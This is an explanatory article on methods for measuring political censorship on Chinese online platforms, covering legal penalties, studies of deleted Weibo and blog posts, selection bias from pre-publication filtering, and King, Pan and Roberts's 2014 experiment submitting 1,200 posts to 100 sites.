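# Measuring and auditing machine-driven political censorship

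## How political censorship on online platforms works

Political censorship on online platforms is the removal, blocking or hiding of speech because a state objects to it, whether officials or companies acting for them do it. Platforms in many countries take material down to comply with local law. China has built by far the largest system, and most measurements come from there, so general claims about how such censorship works are based mostly on China and may not hold for other states.

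The Chinese authorities do not publish a list of what they want removed, so political scientists have tried to infer it by saving posts and checking later which had vanished, submitting posts of their own, and studying leaked orders to platforms. They developed these methods when people did most of the deleting. Software now makes more of the decisions, often before any reader has seen the post, which changes what researchers can conclude from the evidence.

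### What counts, and the forms it takes

Platforms everywhere remove material under their own rules, which is usually called content moderation. In *Service-Level Censorship*, a study for the magazine ChinaFile, Batke and Edelson call a removal censorship only if a government asked for it, formally or informally, and the company would face real consequences for refusing. By this definition, a site that deletes advertisements for a rival is moderating, but it is censoring when it deletes posts about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre.

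That line is clear in principle but hard for outsiders to see, because the same staff often do both jobs. In *Survival Comes First*, Wang (2025) interviewed a reviewer with the pseudonym Chen Lijia, who works at the company that runs China's largest search engine. His team deletes political posts and any advertisement from a firm that is not on the company's list of partners.

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, distinguished three forms of censorship. The state can block a whole site, as the Great Firewall does with Facebook. In their view, this does little to limit what Chinese people can say to each other, since domestic substitutes exist. A platform can also stop a post before it appears, typically because the text contains a forbidden word. Users at the time got round this fairly easily by swapping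 in characters that sound or look alike, such as "river crab" for the similar-sounding "harmonious society", an official slogan. Finally, the platform can delete a post after publication. A person reads the text at this stage, so such substitutions no longer help much.

Platforms have since added a variant that fits none of these neatly. By 2012, according to Batke and Edelson, the microblogging service Weibo had begun to camouflage some posts containing banned words, so that the author still saw the post in its usual place but nobody else could see it. Because the platform deletes nothing and sends no notice, a definition of censorship has to include hiding posts.

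### Why companies do most of the work

Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what their users post. Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated by Georgetown University's CSET, requires a company that discovers forbidden material to stop transmitting it immediately, delete it or take a similar measure, keep a record, and report it to the authorities. Under Article 52, officials who find such material themselves order the company to remove it.

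Article 69 sets the penalties. In the version in force since 1 January 2026, a company that leaves forbidden material up gets a warning and may be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The maximum fine rises to 2 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious, and to 10 million if the consequences are exceptionally severe. Regulators can also close the site or revoke its licence, and in the worst cases they fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each. Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026) gives the regulator's own totals for 2025: 5,811 websites and platforms summoned for talks, 1,646 warnings, 521 fines, and 9,637 sites and apps shut down. These totals cover the enforcement of internet law in general, so they show that regulators do use such powers but not how much of the enforcement concerns politics.

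Green, Sprott and colleagues (2024), in *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China*, conclude that publishers, internet providers, site owners and apps handle day-to-day removal themselves to avoid penalties. They base this on authoritative Party publications, since state secrecy rules out a full count. Above the companies, they find that the Central Propaganda Department, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology share the task of censorship, with a good deal of overlap.

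Censoring online platforms takes a lot of labour. In 2013 King and colleagues estimated that each site had up to 1,000 censors. ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, employs more than 100,000 people, and Wang reports that about a fifth of them review content, though not all of that content is political. Smaller firms can hire contractors, and Batke and Edelson cite a count of more than 3,000 companies that exist only to supply such workers.

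Batke and Edelson infer that the state does not supply a master list of banned words, because studies have repeatedly found that blocklists differ from company to company and change over time. When a particular case bothers officials, they send platforms a directive, an instruction about what to remove, limit or promote. In August 2023 one directive ordered platforms to remove everything about a band called Slap, including lyrics, hashtags and merchandise, but to leave up material that criticised the band. Otherwise, companies work from broad categories. Caixin Global (2020) described rules against posts that spread rumours, defame national martyrs or disrupt social order. Zheng (2026), in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*, reports a newer set, in force since 1 September 2026, that forbids content creators from "maliciously collecting and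 rehashing negative information", which could cover almost any critical history of a policy.

Vagueness of this kind is useful to the state. A complete list of banned content would give companies an excuse for leaving up anything missing from it, whereas companies that are unsure what is banned tend to remove more than they have to. A former ByteDance censor named Zeng said in an interview in the Taipei Times (2022) that "sometimes you will go beyond and censor more harshly".

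Platforms have a commercial reason to censor less, because lively arguments keep users on a site. The social scientist Blake Miller, whose work Batke and Edelson cite, examined censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo and found that the company disobeyed directives when compliance would have hurt its business. Officials apparently suspect this. According to procurement records, the Cyberspace Administration hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2020 to build a system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and test how they responded. Foreign researchers run much the same test on those platforms from outside.

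### One post, five outcomes

Suppose a man in a county town writes on a local forum that the government has taken farmland without paying for it, and that the villagers will meet outside its offices on Friday. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) submitted posts to 100 sites and found that five things can happen to a post like his.

Software reviews each post first, in an instant. It usually checks the text against a list of keywords, though site owners can also set it to consider who is posting, their internet address, and what they have posted before. If the software flags nothing, the post is published immediately. A human censor may then read it, generally within a day, and either leave it up or delete it.

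If the filter catches the post, the site puts it in a queue that the public cannot see and typically tells the author that it is under review. A censor reads it within a day or two and either releases it (held and then published) or discards it (held and then deleted), in which case readers never learn that it existed. In the fifth outcome, the site blocks the author's account because of this post and earlier ones, and he gets an error message the next time he tries to post.

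A researcher who collects public posts and checks on them later can follow only the first three of these paths, and cannot tell the third from the first if they first see the post after its release. Posts that censors discard from the queue never enter the sample. This causes selection bias, meaning that the posts the researcher can see differ systematically from all the posts people submitted.

In 2014, software decided which posts to hold and people decided which to delete. Chen told Wang that AI now blocks a lot of content through keyword filtering before reviewers see it. His company normally publishes posts before reviewing them, but it reviews them first around the 4 June anniversary of the Tiananmen killings and the National Day holiday in October. Since December 2022, as Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post*, the law has required platforms to approve every comment on news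 before it appears.

People still supply terms for automated filters to block. Chen looks out for new code words and reports them to his managers, who have them added to the filter. One was a misspelling of "egg fried rice", a dish that figures in a joke about the death of Mao Zedong's son in the Korean War. Chen is sure that software cannot replace him. He points out that "concentration camp" is harmless alone but sensitive next to "Xinjiang", which is a weak example because a keyword filter can easily require two words together. A better example is a post his managers once made him delete, which contained no forbidden words but asked why Chiang Kai-shek had not assassinated Mao when he had the chance in Chongqing. Chen thought the question perfectly normal and only later worked out that nobody may suggest killing a great man.

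### Describing a filter's mistakes

Keyword lists are the simplest kind of filter. Many newer filters are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. A classifier gives each item a numerical score for how strongly it resembles the target category, and acts on items that score above a set threshold. In an email spam filter, for example, a message promising a prize might score 0.93, and a note from your sister 0.04. With a threshold of 0.8, the prize message goes to the junk folder. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches more spam, but also some legitimate messages, such as a reminder from the dentist.

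Three rates describe how well this works. For example, an inbox might contain 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam. If a filter sends 99 messages to junk, 90 might be spam and 9 ordinary mail.

- Recall is the share of the targets that the filter catches: 90 of 100 spam messages, or 90 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it wrongly catches: 9 of 900 ordinary messages, or 1 per cent.
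- Precision is the share of caught items that really were targets: 90 of 99, or about 91 per cent.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the targets are. If *s* is the share of targets among all items, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

In a hypothetical set of a million posts, of which the state wants 1,000 removed, a filter with the same 90 per cent recall and 1 per cent false positive rate would catch 900 of the targets and 9,990 of the other posts. Its precision would fall to about 8 per cent, meaning that about eleven of every twelve posts it caught would be mistakes. These mistakes add wages and delay if the filter only holds posts for a person to read, but they suppress speech the state did not target if it rejects posts outright.

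The penalties push companies to set a low threshold for flagging posts. Article 69 sets fines for leaving forbidden posts up but none for taking harmless posts down. However, a lower threshold means paying for more review and losing users who get annoyed.

These terms, borrowed from spam filtering, are also harder to apply to censorship. The owner of an inbox can say which messages were spam, but the correct decision in censorship depends on what the state wanted removed. Outsiders do not know this, and companies often have to guess because the rules are vague. Any published error rate for a censor's filter therefore compares the filter's decisions with somebody's reconstruction of the rules.

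### What a measurement has to establish

Someone who finds the farmland post missing has learned little until they know what the censors removed, who or what removed it, and why.

To measure political censorship on a platform, researchers need the posts that stayed up as well as those that vanished, so that they can calculate a removal rate. They also need an estimate of the posts that never appeared. Official totals are a poor substitute for this data. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the removal of more than 5.61 million items in one campaign, but it does not break down the total by target, and the targets included fabricated news, vulgar images and the impersonation of real people.

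When a post disappears, a filter, a company reviewer or an official with a directive may have removed it. The author may also have deleted it, or the site may have malfunctioned. In 2011, King and colleagues could easily tell censorship from outages because censored pages carried a notice. Many platforms have since stopped showing such notices.

The reason for a deletion is the hardest thing to establish. The company may have been following an order, being cautious or protecting its revenue. Even when a deletion clearly reflects the state's wishes, its purpose may be unclear. One theory is that censors suppress criticism of the government. Another is that they suppress posts with collective action potential, meaning posts about events that involve or could spur protest or organised crowds, whatever view the posts take of the government. The farmland post accuses officials and announces a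 gathering, so its deletion fits both theories. To tell the theories apart, a researcher needs posts that either criticise the government or have collective action potential, but not both.

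## Counting posts that disappear after publication

The simplest way to collect both deleted and surviving posts is to copy posts soon after they appear and check later which ones are gone. The copies preserve the text that censors removed.

David Bamman, Brendan O'Connor and Noah Smith published an early study of this kind in 2012. According to *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (Fu, Chan and Chau, 2013), Bamman's team collected 56 million posts from Weibo's public timeline, a running feed of recent posts from across the site. They then checked a random sample of about 1.3 million and found that 212,583, or 16.25 per cent, had disappeared. To find politically sensitive words, they compared Weibo with Chinese-language posts on Twitter, which Chinese censors could not delete, and treated words much more common on Twitter as candidates. They checked how often Weibo posts containing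 these words disappeared, and found unusually high rates for some of the words. Posts from Tibet and Qinghai also disappeared at higher rates than posts from other provinces.

The 16.25 per cent figure includes all deletions, so the censorship rate must be lower. Weibo carried a huge amount of spam, which any platform deletes, and Fu and colleagues point out that spam still dominated the most frequent deleted terms after Bamman's team had tried to filter it out. Users also delete their own posts, because of a typo, a quarrel or a warning from a worried relative.

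### Working out who deleted a post

Researchers could partly tell from Weibo's error messages whether a user or the company had removed a post. A program that requested a missing post through Weibo's API, the interface for outside programs, received either "weibo does not exist" or "permission denied". Weibo never explained the difference, so Fu and colleagues tested posts whose cause of deletion they already knew. Posts that users had deleted themselves returned "weibo does not exist". Users had no setting that would close a post to outsiders, so "permission denied" had to mean that the company had restricted the post.

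In the United States, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2012) similarly took "does not exist" to mean that the author had deleted the post, in *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site*. A year later, they reported in *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013) that the same reply sometimes followed censorship. A count of "permission denied" replies therefore contains almost no false positives, but its recall is unknown, because a post that a censor erases completely returns the same "does not exist" reply as one its author deleted.

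A researcher can use the two replies to put limits on the censorship rate. Zhu and colleagues collected 2.38 million posts from users who often wrote about sensitive subjects, and found that 4.5 per cent returned "permission denied" and 8.3 per cent returned "does not exist". Weibo had therefore censored between 4.5 and 12.8 per cent of these posts. The limits are proportionally much further apart for a broader set of users. The University of Hong Kong's *Open Weiboscope Data Access* page lists 226.8 million posts from 2012, of which 10.9 million had disappeared but only 86,083 returned "permission denied". Censors may have removed between about 0.04 and 4.8 per cent of them.

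On WeChat, a messaging app where organisations publish articles through public accounts, a reader who opens a removed article sees a notice that its content broke the rules. WeChat offers no API and search engines do not index it, so King-wa Fu's group at the University of Hong Kong had to write software that operates the app itself. Their project, WeChatscope, has revisited articles since January 2018 and now follows more than 4,000 accounts. Facebook gives outsiders less information, so *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of posts by American news publishers, could establish that a post had disappeared but not whether Facebook or the publisher had removed it.

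For *PoliTok-DE*, Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025) saved TikTok posts about the 2025 German federal election and requested them again 16 months later, when 39.7 per cent were unavailable. TikTok returns one status code for posts that their creators deleted or made private, and several others for posts the platform acted on. Based on these codes, creators accounted for 67.4 per cent of the missing posts and TikTok for 32.6 per cent. Blaming the platform for every missing post would have overstated its role about threefold. TikTok's share also includes posts it had only age-restricted or blocked in some places, and it reflects the company's own rules more than any state's wishes.

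The delay before the return visit also affects the count. When Ruiz and colleagues made their last visit to an earlier collection of posts, on a state election in Saxony, after four and a half months, 18.7 per cent of the posts had gone. Creators' share of the deletions grew with time. A visit soon after publication therefore mostly records removals by the platform, while a later one also includes many posts that creators deleted themselves.

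### Choosing whose posts to follow

Platforms limit how many requests a program can make per hour, so a researcher must choose between checking many users rarely and checking a few users often. This choice largely determines what they find.

Weiboscope, which Fu's group began running on Weibo in 2011, checked some groups of users more often than others. It started from about 350,000 accounts with at least 1,000 followers. It checked fewer than ten scholars of Chinese media every three minutes, about 5,000 of their contacts (mostly dissident writers, journalists and academics) every six hours, and about 38,000 verified users with large followings once a day. When a post had disappeared from a user's timeline since the previous check, the system requested that post individually to confirm that it was gone and record the error message. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that the project also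 followed randomly chosen accounts, and that Fu had published 1,256 censored image posts about the Tiananmen killings from the project's archive.

Zhu and colleagues took a narrower approach, starting with 25 users who stood out for posting on sensitive subjects. They added people those users had reposted more than five times, and kept anyone who then lost more than five posts. This gave them 3,567 accounts, which they checked every minute. On 20 July 2012, the only day they could compare the two systems, theirs found 1,056 "permission denied" posts and Weiboscope found 54. Their count comes from people whom censors already had reason to watch, so it should not be applied to the average Weibo user.

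Fu and colleagues identified a related problem with comparing deleted and surviving posts. Censors may watch a dissident's account closely and ignore a teacher's, so words typical of dissidents will turn up in deleted posts even if the words themselves don't trigger deletion. To control for differences between users, they matched each censored post with two uncensored posts by the same person. Between January and June 2012 they found 17,594 censored posts by 4,667 users, and nearly all of these users had enough uncensored posts to make a match.

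They then calculated a relative risk for each term:

relative risk = (frequency in censored posts + 0.5) / (frequency in uncensored posts + 0.5)

A value of 1 means the term is equally common in both groups. Adding 0.5 keeps the ratio finite when a term never appears in the uncensored posts. The name of Chen Guangcheng, a blind activist who had taken refuge in the American embassy, scored about 47. The name of Bo Xilai, a Politburo member who fell from power that spring, scored 7. "Refuting rumours" scored about 5, perhaps because people used the phrase to ask whether a story was true.

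Fu (2021), in *A Systematic Analysis of Social Media Censorship in China*, applied the same idea to 2,280 pairs of WeChat articles, matching them by topic as well as by account. Articles that attached more specific names and dates to a controversy were more likely to disappear. One censored article had backed the Chinese government against Donald Trump.

Matching shows which words are associated with deletion, but not how common deletion is, because the researcher fixes the ratio of censored to uncensored posts in advance. A random sample of users is better for estimating how common deletion is, although it yields few cases. In *Limited Early Warnings and Public Attention to Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China* (2020), Zhu, Fu and colleagues followed 52,268 randomly chosen Weibo accounts during the first weeks of the pandemic, checking them every 15 to 20 minutes, and found only eight posts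 that Weibo had censored after publication. Weibo may have deleted very little from ordinary users, or it may have blocked most of the posts it objected to before they appeared. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers note that they could not see posts the site had filtered.

### Bursts of discussion on 1,382 sites

The best-known study of this kind is the 2013 article by King and colleagues. It covered blogs and local forums, which carried a large share of Chinese online discussion in 2011, but not microblogs such as Weibo. The team built programs that copied posts from 1,382 sites before censors, who read by hand and were slower, reached them. A blogging service run by the company Sina supplied 59 per cent of the posts, and many smaller sites supplied the rest.

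A random sample of all posts would have contained little about any one subject, so the researchers chose 85 topics in advance and sorted them by how sensitive they expected each to be. The artist and dissident Ai Weiwei was in the high group, the one-child policy in the middle group and a popular online game in the low group. They defined each topic by keywords and collected 3,674,698 posts over six months, then drew 127,283 of these at random for closer analysis. Further collections from other periods brought the total to 11,382,221.

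Censors deleted about 13 per cent of posts overall, and King and colleagues' guesses about which topics were sensitive predicted deletion rather poorly. Censors deleted 24 per cent of posts on the topics expected to be most sensitive, 17 per cent in the middle group and 16 per cent in the low group. Timing mattered more. Online discussion of most subjects is quiet for long periods and then jumps when something happens. King and colleagues called these jumps bursts, and identified them as days when the number of posts on a topic rose more than three standard deviations (a measure of ordinary day-to-day variation) above its usual level. They found 87 bursts in 67 of the topics.

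They read the posts in each burst to identify the event behind it and assigned the event to one of five categories: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy, and other news. An event had collective action potential if it involved a protest or crowd offline, concerned people who had organised such gatherings before, or touched on the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to protests before. Two people who knew Chinese politics applied these rules separately and agreed on 86 of the 87 events, differing only over an incident in which students threw shoes and eggs at Fang Binxing, the designer of the Great Firewall.

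The category describes the event, so every post in a burst gets the same label, whatever its author wrote. King and colleagues thought censors worked the same way, because it is much easier to tell whether a post is about the riots in a certain town than whether it might cause another riot.

For each burst they then calculated what they called censorship magnitude:

censorship magnitude = share of posts censored inside the burst − share censored outside all bursts

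Outside bursts, censors typically removed 3 to 5 per cent of posts on a topic. If they removed 4 per cent outside a burst and 31 per cent during it, the magnitude would be 27 percentage points, which was the average for events with collective action potential. The average was −1 point for government policy and −4 for other news, so censors deleted slightly smaller shares of those posts during bursts than outside them.

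Some of the heavily censored events involved no dispute with the state. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour spread in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy it. Censors removed posts about the rush, and were much more likely to do so on local sites than on national ones. On a local site in Wenzhou, censors deleted all the posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had the central government's support but also a record of organising people. But censors mostly left alone the bursts of posts about rising food prices and a new indoor smoking ban.

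Because censorship magnitude is a difference, it measures changes in effort and can make a permanently banned subject look tolerated. King and colleagues plotted deletion rates over time and found that posts about pornography and posts criticizing the censors were heavily deleted throughout the six months, with little further increase during bursts.

### Critical and supportive posts

The last step was to check whether censors treated criticism more harshly than praise. This needs the share of critical posts that censors deleted, and nobody can read millions of posts to get it. King and colleagues had people sort a small sample into posts that criticised the state, posts that supported it, and posts that were factual or irrelevant. A program that King had developed with Daniel Hopkins then estimated the mix of the categories in the whole collection, without having to classify each post correctly.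 They ran it once on the deleted posts and once on the survivors, and combined the two results using Bayes' theorem:

P(deleted | critical) = P(critical | deleted) P(deleted) / [P(critical | deleted) P(deleted) + P(critical | surviving) P(surviving)]

Suppose censors delete 700 of 1,000 posts about a protest. If half the deleted posts and a third of the surviving ones are critical, censors have deleted 350 critical posts and left 100 up, which means they removed about 78 per cent of the critical posts.

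In the real data, the researchers examined three events that clearly fitted their definition of collective action: the arrest of Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition. Censors deleted about 80 per cent of the posts about these events, and the rate was no higher for critical posts than for supportive ones. For the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, they deleted about 10 per cent of both critical and supportive posts. The same pattern held in a random sample of posts from all the bursts.

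One blogger called the government of Yulin, in Shaanxi province, shameless and greedy and wrote that its officials all kept mistresses, and the post stayed online. Censors deleted another blogger's post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for people who lost their homes. King and colleagues concluded that censors aimed to prevent collective action and let criticism stand. Other researchers have since disputed this conclusion.

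The 80 per cent figure may be too low, because most surviving posts in such bursts contained the keywords but had nothing to do with the event. It is less certain that censors removed the missing posts. Some removed pages carried cartoons of the internet police, which no author could have put there, but the notice that King and colleagues quote said that the page "does not exist, has been deleted, or is being investigated". That wording rules out a broken server, but not a frightened author deleting the post. If authors delete more of their own posts when a protest is in the news, some of the difference in deletion rates between posts about protests and posts about policies is due to authors' fear rather than censors.

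### Posts that never appeared

All these studies start from published posts, so they miss any that filters blocked before publication. This selection bias can be badly misleading, and King and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that it could have affected their own results.

Suppose users submit 1,000 critical posts and 1,000 supportive ones. A filter permanently blocks 400 critical posts and no supportive ones. Human censors then read the remaining posts and delete one in ten, whatever opinion it expresses.

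| | Critical posts | Supportive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the filter | 400 | 0 |
| Published | 600 | 1,000 |
| Deleted after publication | 60 | 100 |
| Removal rate an observer sees | 10% | 10% |
| Actual removal rate | 46% | 10% |

Suppose an observer who collects only published posts sees 60 of 600 critical posts and 100 of 1,000 other posts disappear, and concludes that censors do not target criticism. In fact, critical posts are more than four times as likely to be censored, because many are blocked before publication and never enter the sample. Classifying error messages carefully would not correct this, and a larger sample would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

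In general, if the filter stops a share *q* of posts and censors delete a share *p* of those that get through,

actual removal rate = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*

while the observer sees only *p*. For the critical posts this gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. The actual rate can never be lower than *p*, so a count of published posts that the censors deleted understates total removal whenever a filter is at work. Comparisons between groups can go wrong in either direction. A filter that catches the angriest posts leaves censors with the milder ones, for example, and they might then delete fewer critical posts than supportive ones.

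This bias could undermine some of the 2013 findings more than others. A little filtering would be enough to overturn the finding that critical and supportive posts about policy were treated equally. If filters stopped one critical post in ten and no supportive ones, the true censorship rates would be 19 per cent for critical posts and 10 per cent for supportive ones. Far more filtering would be needed to close the gap between posts about protests and posts about policy. Even if filters stopped no posts about protests, they would have to stop about 78 per cent of critical posts about policy before publication for those posts to reach the 80 per cent removal rate of posts about protests. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of harsh posts that King and colleagues found online.

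The same problem occurs outside China. Ruiz and colleagues collected each day's TikTok posts four days later, because the company's research interface takes time to update. TikTok reports that about 94 per cent of removals under its own rules happen within a day of publication, so most of the posts it removed were probably gone before the researchers collected their data.

Published posts contain no information about *q*. Only users whose posts were stopped can see that something has happened, and sometimes even they cannot. In 2012 Weibo told some users that their post broke its rules. It told others that "server data synchronization" had delayed their post, when in fact a person was checking the text. Users whose posts Weibo had camouflaged got no message. To estimate *q*, researchers have to submit posts themselves and check from other accounts whether they appear.

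## Testing for removal before publication

Users know only about their own blocked posts, and platforms do not share their records, so a researcher who wants the full set of submissions has to write the posts herself.

Early tests of this kind were small. For the OpenNet Initiative's *Filtering by Domestic Blog Providers in China* (2005), researchers opened blogs on three Chinese hosting services and tried to post 987 keywords that hackers had found in a file inside the messaging program QQ. Blogbus filtered 18 of the words, Blogcn 19 and Blogdriver 350. All three let through the Chinese shorthand for 4 June if the tester put a dash in the middle.

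Rebecca MacKinnon's team then moved from single words to whole passages, posting 108 of them on 15 blog hosts (MacKinnon, 2008, *Studying Chinese blog censorship*). The passages came from sources ranging from Xinhua to dissident websites. The most lenient host deleted one passage and the strictest deleted more than half. According to Radio Free Asia's *How China Censors Blogs*, no passage disappeared from all 15. The most widely removed was a news item about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, which 13 hosts deleted.

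These tests showed that companies censor very differently, but they could not show which features of a passage made a host delete it. MacKinnon's passages differed in subject, tone, vocabulary and length at once. To separate these causes, a researcher has to vary one feature while holding the others constant, and randomly assign posts to accounts.

### One hundred sites and 1,200 posts

King and colleagues tested for removal before publication in an experiment published in 2014. They chose 97 of China's top blogging sites, which represented 87 per cent of blog posts, and the microblogs Sina Weibo, Tencent Weibo and Sohu Weibo. Private firms ran 55 of the 100 sites, state-owned enterprises ran 25 and the government ran 20. The team opened two accounts on each site and submitted two posts from each account in each of three rounds between 18 April and 4 July 2013, for a total of 1,200 posts.

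Before each round, the researchers searched the news for events that people were discussing heavily online. Over the three rounds they found four with collective action potential:

- the funeral of Qiu Cuo, a young Tibetan mother who had set herself on fire in protest, which drew demonstrators
- a revolt in Panxu, a village in Fujian, where people said officials had underpaid them for farmland taken to build a golf course
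- a music album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment
- a clash in Xinjiang between police and Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in which 24 people died

For comparison, the researchers used eight events that involved the government but no protest, such as fines for driving through yellow lights, a rental tax and the investigation of a vice governor of Sichuan.

Native Chinese speakers wrote posts supporting and criticising the government on every event, using real posts as models. The posts fell into four types, depending on whether they concerned a collective action event and whether they supported or criticised the government. An account that both praised and condemned the police in Panxu would have looked odd, so each account submitted either a supportive post about a collective action event and a critical post about an event without collective action, or the reverse. Each account's pair,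 the order of its two posts and the events they discussed were chosen at random.

The team also used blocking, which means randomising only among posts that already match on some feature, so that the feature cannot explain a difference in the results. Posts in the groups being compared contained the same keywords, the same assistants wrote all four types, and every post was between 100 and 200 characters long. If different assistants had written different types, one who often used insults might have written most of the critical posts, and censors might have been reacting to the insults.

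After submitting each post, the researchers recorded whether the site had held it. If the post appeared, they checked on it from computers inside and outside China.

### What the sites held and what they removed

Of the 100 sites, 66 used automated review on at least some submissions. The sites held 40 per cent of all submissions for review and never published 63 per cent of those, or about a quarter of the total.

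The quarter is a rough figure. King and colleagues report that the sites with automated review held 52 per cent of the posts they received. If those 66 sites had received 66 per cent of all posts, they would have held 34 per cent of the total, not 40 per cent. Posts lost to broken sites or expired accounts might explain some of the gap. If the lower figure is right, about a fifth of submissions never appeared.

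The figure also can't be applied to the average Chinese user, because the experiment gave a small government forum the same weight as Weibo. Government sites held the largest share of posts for review and private sites the smallest, although private sites tended to have the most users. The accounts were also new, and the software can factor in a user's history, so an established user might have faced less review.

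King and colleagues think government and private sites differ because of who can be punished. An employee of a government site who lets a protest post through can lose his job immediately, but the government usually cannot directly fire a private firm's employee. Private sites, which also have a commercial reason to censor less, tended to publish first and delete later.

Writing about a collective action event, such as a protest, raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event, compared with writing about other events in the same period. Because topics were assigned at random, the gap could not be due to the kind of person who chooses to write about protests, as it might be in a study of other people's posts.

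Criticism of the government had no clear effect. King and colleagues compared supportive and critical posts on each of the 12 events, and the critical posts fared slightly worse on six and slightly better on the other six. Only one of the twelve 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero, and the probability of at least one doing so by chance is nearly half.

Each of these comparisons is weak on its own. The policy events had about 75 posts apiece, roughly half of them critical, and chance alone can easily produce a gap of 20 points in a sample that small. The even split in the direction of the estimates is more persuasive than any single result, because a consistent bias of even 10 points against critics would have pushed most estimates the same way.

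The team also tested two events that resembled collective action but fell outside their definition. One was the annual 1 July protest in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland. The other was an online campaign that Ye Haiyan, a women's rights advocate, started after a school principal took six girls to a hotel. Neither event brought thousands of people onto mainland streets, and posts about them were no more likely to be censored than posts about ordinary policy, within the margin of error.

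To study criticism of Xi Jinping himself, King and colleagues went back to saving published posts. In December 2013 Xi queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and the visit prompted many comments on subjects ranging from house prices to the absence of elections. Censors deleted 18 per cent of the critical posts and 14 per cent of the supportive ones, and the confidence intervals overlap. This part of the work was observational, so it is open to the same selection bias as the earlier studies.

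### How little of the selecting the software did

To find out how much of the protest effect came from the software that held posts, and how much from the people who read them, King and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. Here the cause is writing about a protest, the intermediate step is the automated hold, and the outcome is censorship. In the simplest case, the part that passes through the hold is a product:

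effect through review = (share of protest posts held − share of other posts held) × (increase in the chance of censorship when a site holds a post)

Suppose filters held 50 per cent of protest posts and 20 per cent of other posts, and a hold raised the chance of censorship by 50 percentage points. Multiplying the difference in hold rates by the effect of a hold gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so 15 points of the protest effect would come from the software. If filters held 41 per cent of protest posts and 40 per cent of the others, only half a point would come from the software.

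The software's choice of which posts to hold had an estimated effect of 0.003 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.007 to 0.016), or about three extra removals per 1,000 posts about protests. The total effect of writing about a protest was 200 to 400 extra removals per 1,000 posts. Nearly all the political selection came from the people who read the posts.

King and colleagues' suggestion that censors largely ignored the software's judgement goes further than their estimate supports. A filter that holds posts almost at random adds almost nothing to the selection, even if censors delete everything it holds. Most held posts did disappear, so the filters could have silenced many people while being very bad at distinguishing posts about protests from posts about tax policy.

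The estimate also depends on an assumption that the experiment could not guarantee, because it randomized the topic of each post but not which posts the sites held. If some feature of a post, such as an angry phrase, made both the filter and the human censor more likely to act, the analysis could attribute the censorship to the wrong one.

The same data suggest that the 2013 study of deleted posts did not miss a bias against critics in filtering before publication. Sites held supportive posts slightly more often than critical ones for nine of the 12 events, and for two of those nine, the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

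Two features of the design weaken this reassurance. The researchers put the same keywords in supportive and critical posts, which removed some of the differences a keyword filter might have reacted to in ordinary writing, where critics may use words that supporters avoid. They also could not know everything that Chinese users were trying to submit, and their writers worked only from posts that sites had published immediately, including some that censors later deleted. Any kind of post that filters always stopped would have been missing from those examples.

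### Recovering the trigger words

The researchers wanted to know why filters would hold praise for the government. They could not work out the exact list of forbidden words, since the posts contained far more different words than there were posts. They could, however, rank words by how strongly they were associated with being held, using a measure borrowed from search engines:

score of a word = number of times it appears in held posts / number of posts not held that contain it

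If "demonstration" appeared 30 times in held posts and in 10 posts that were published immediately, it would score 3. If "weather" appeared 10 times in held posts and in 20 others, it would score 0.5.

The top of the list, as King and colleagues translate it, included "masses", "incident", "terror", "Xinjiang", "go on the streets", "Dalai Lama", "to bribe" and "corruption". Supporters of the government use most of these words too. Posts praising a new anti-corruption policy were queued more often than posts attacking it, apparently because they used the word "corruption" more. The Chinese for "anti-corruption" contains the word for "corruption", so a simple match for "corruption" also catches "anti-corruption".

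A high score does not prove that a word was a trigger, because a harmless word that often appears next to a forbidden one will also score well. The researchers checked their results against a list of review keywords, dated April 2013, that a software company supplied to its clients. The only recovered words missing from the list concerned events after that date.

### Running a forum to learn the software

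King and colleagues found that list while setting up their own social media site. They bought a web address, rented space on a server in China and installed a popular forum program, which made them customers whose questions the software company's support staff were paid to answer. They chose this approach over interviewing censors because interviews are risky for the censors and usually give only part of the picture.

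The program's automated review was off until the owner switched it on, and it had many options. It could take account of keywords, internet addresses, past posts, and a user's last login, points earned on the site or payments. The program could also hold every post during a chosen period, or stop people posting at certain hours. Owners could assign different censors to spam and to politics, and delete posts in bulk by date, length or author. Other companies sold plug-ins that they said blocked keywords better.

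Each site chose its own tools, which helps explain why earlier researchers had found keyword lists that contradicted each other. King and colleagues suggest the government may have encouraged this variety so that companies would compete to build better censorship technology.

In 2013, a software vendor's support staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this ratio, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting government employees and the internet police. Firms may not have followed the vendor's advice.

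### Accounts, identities and risk

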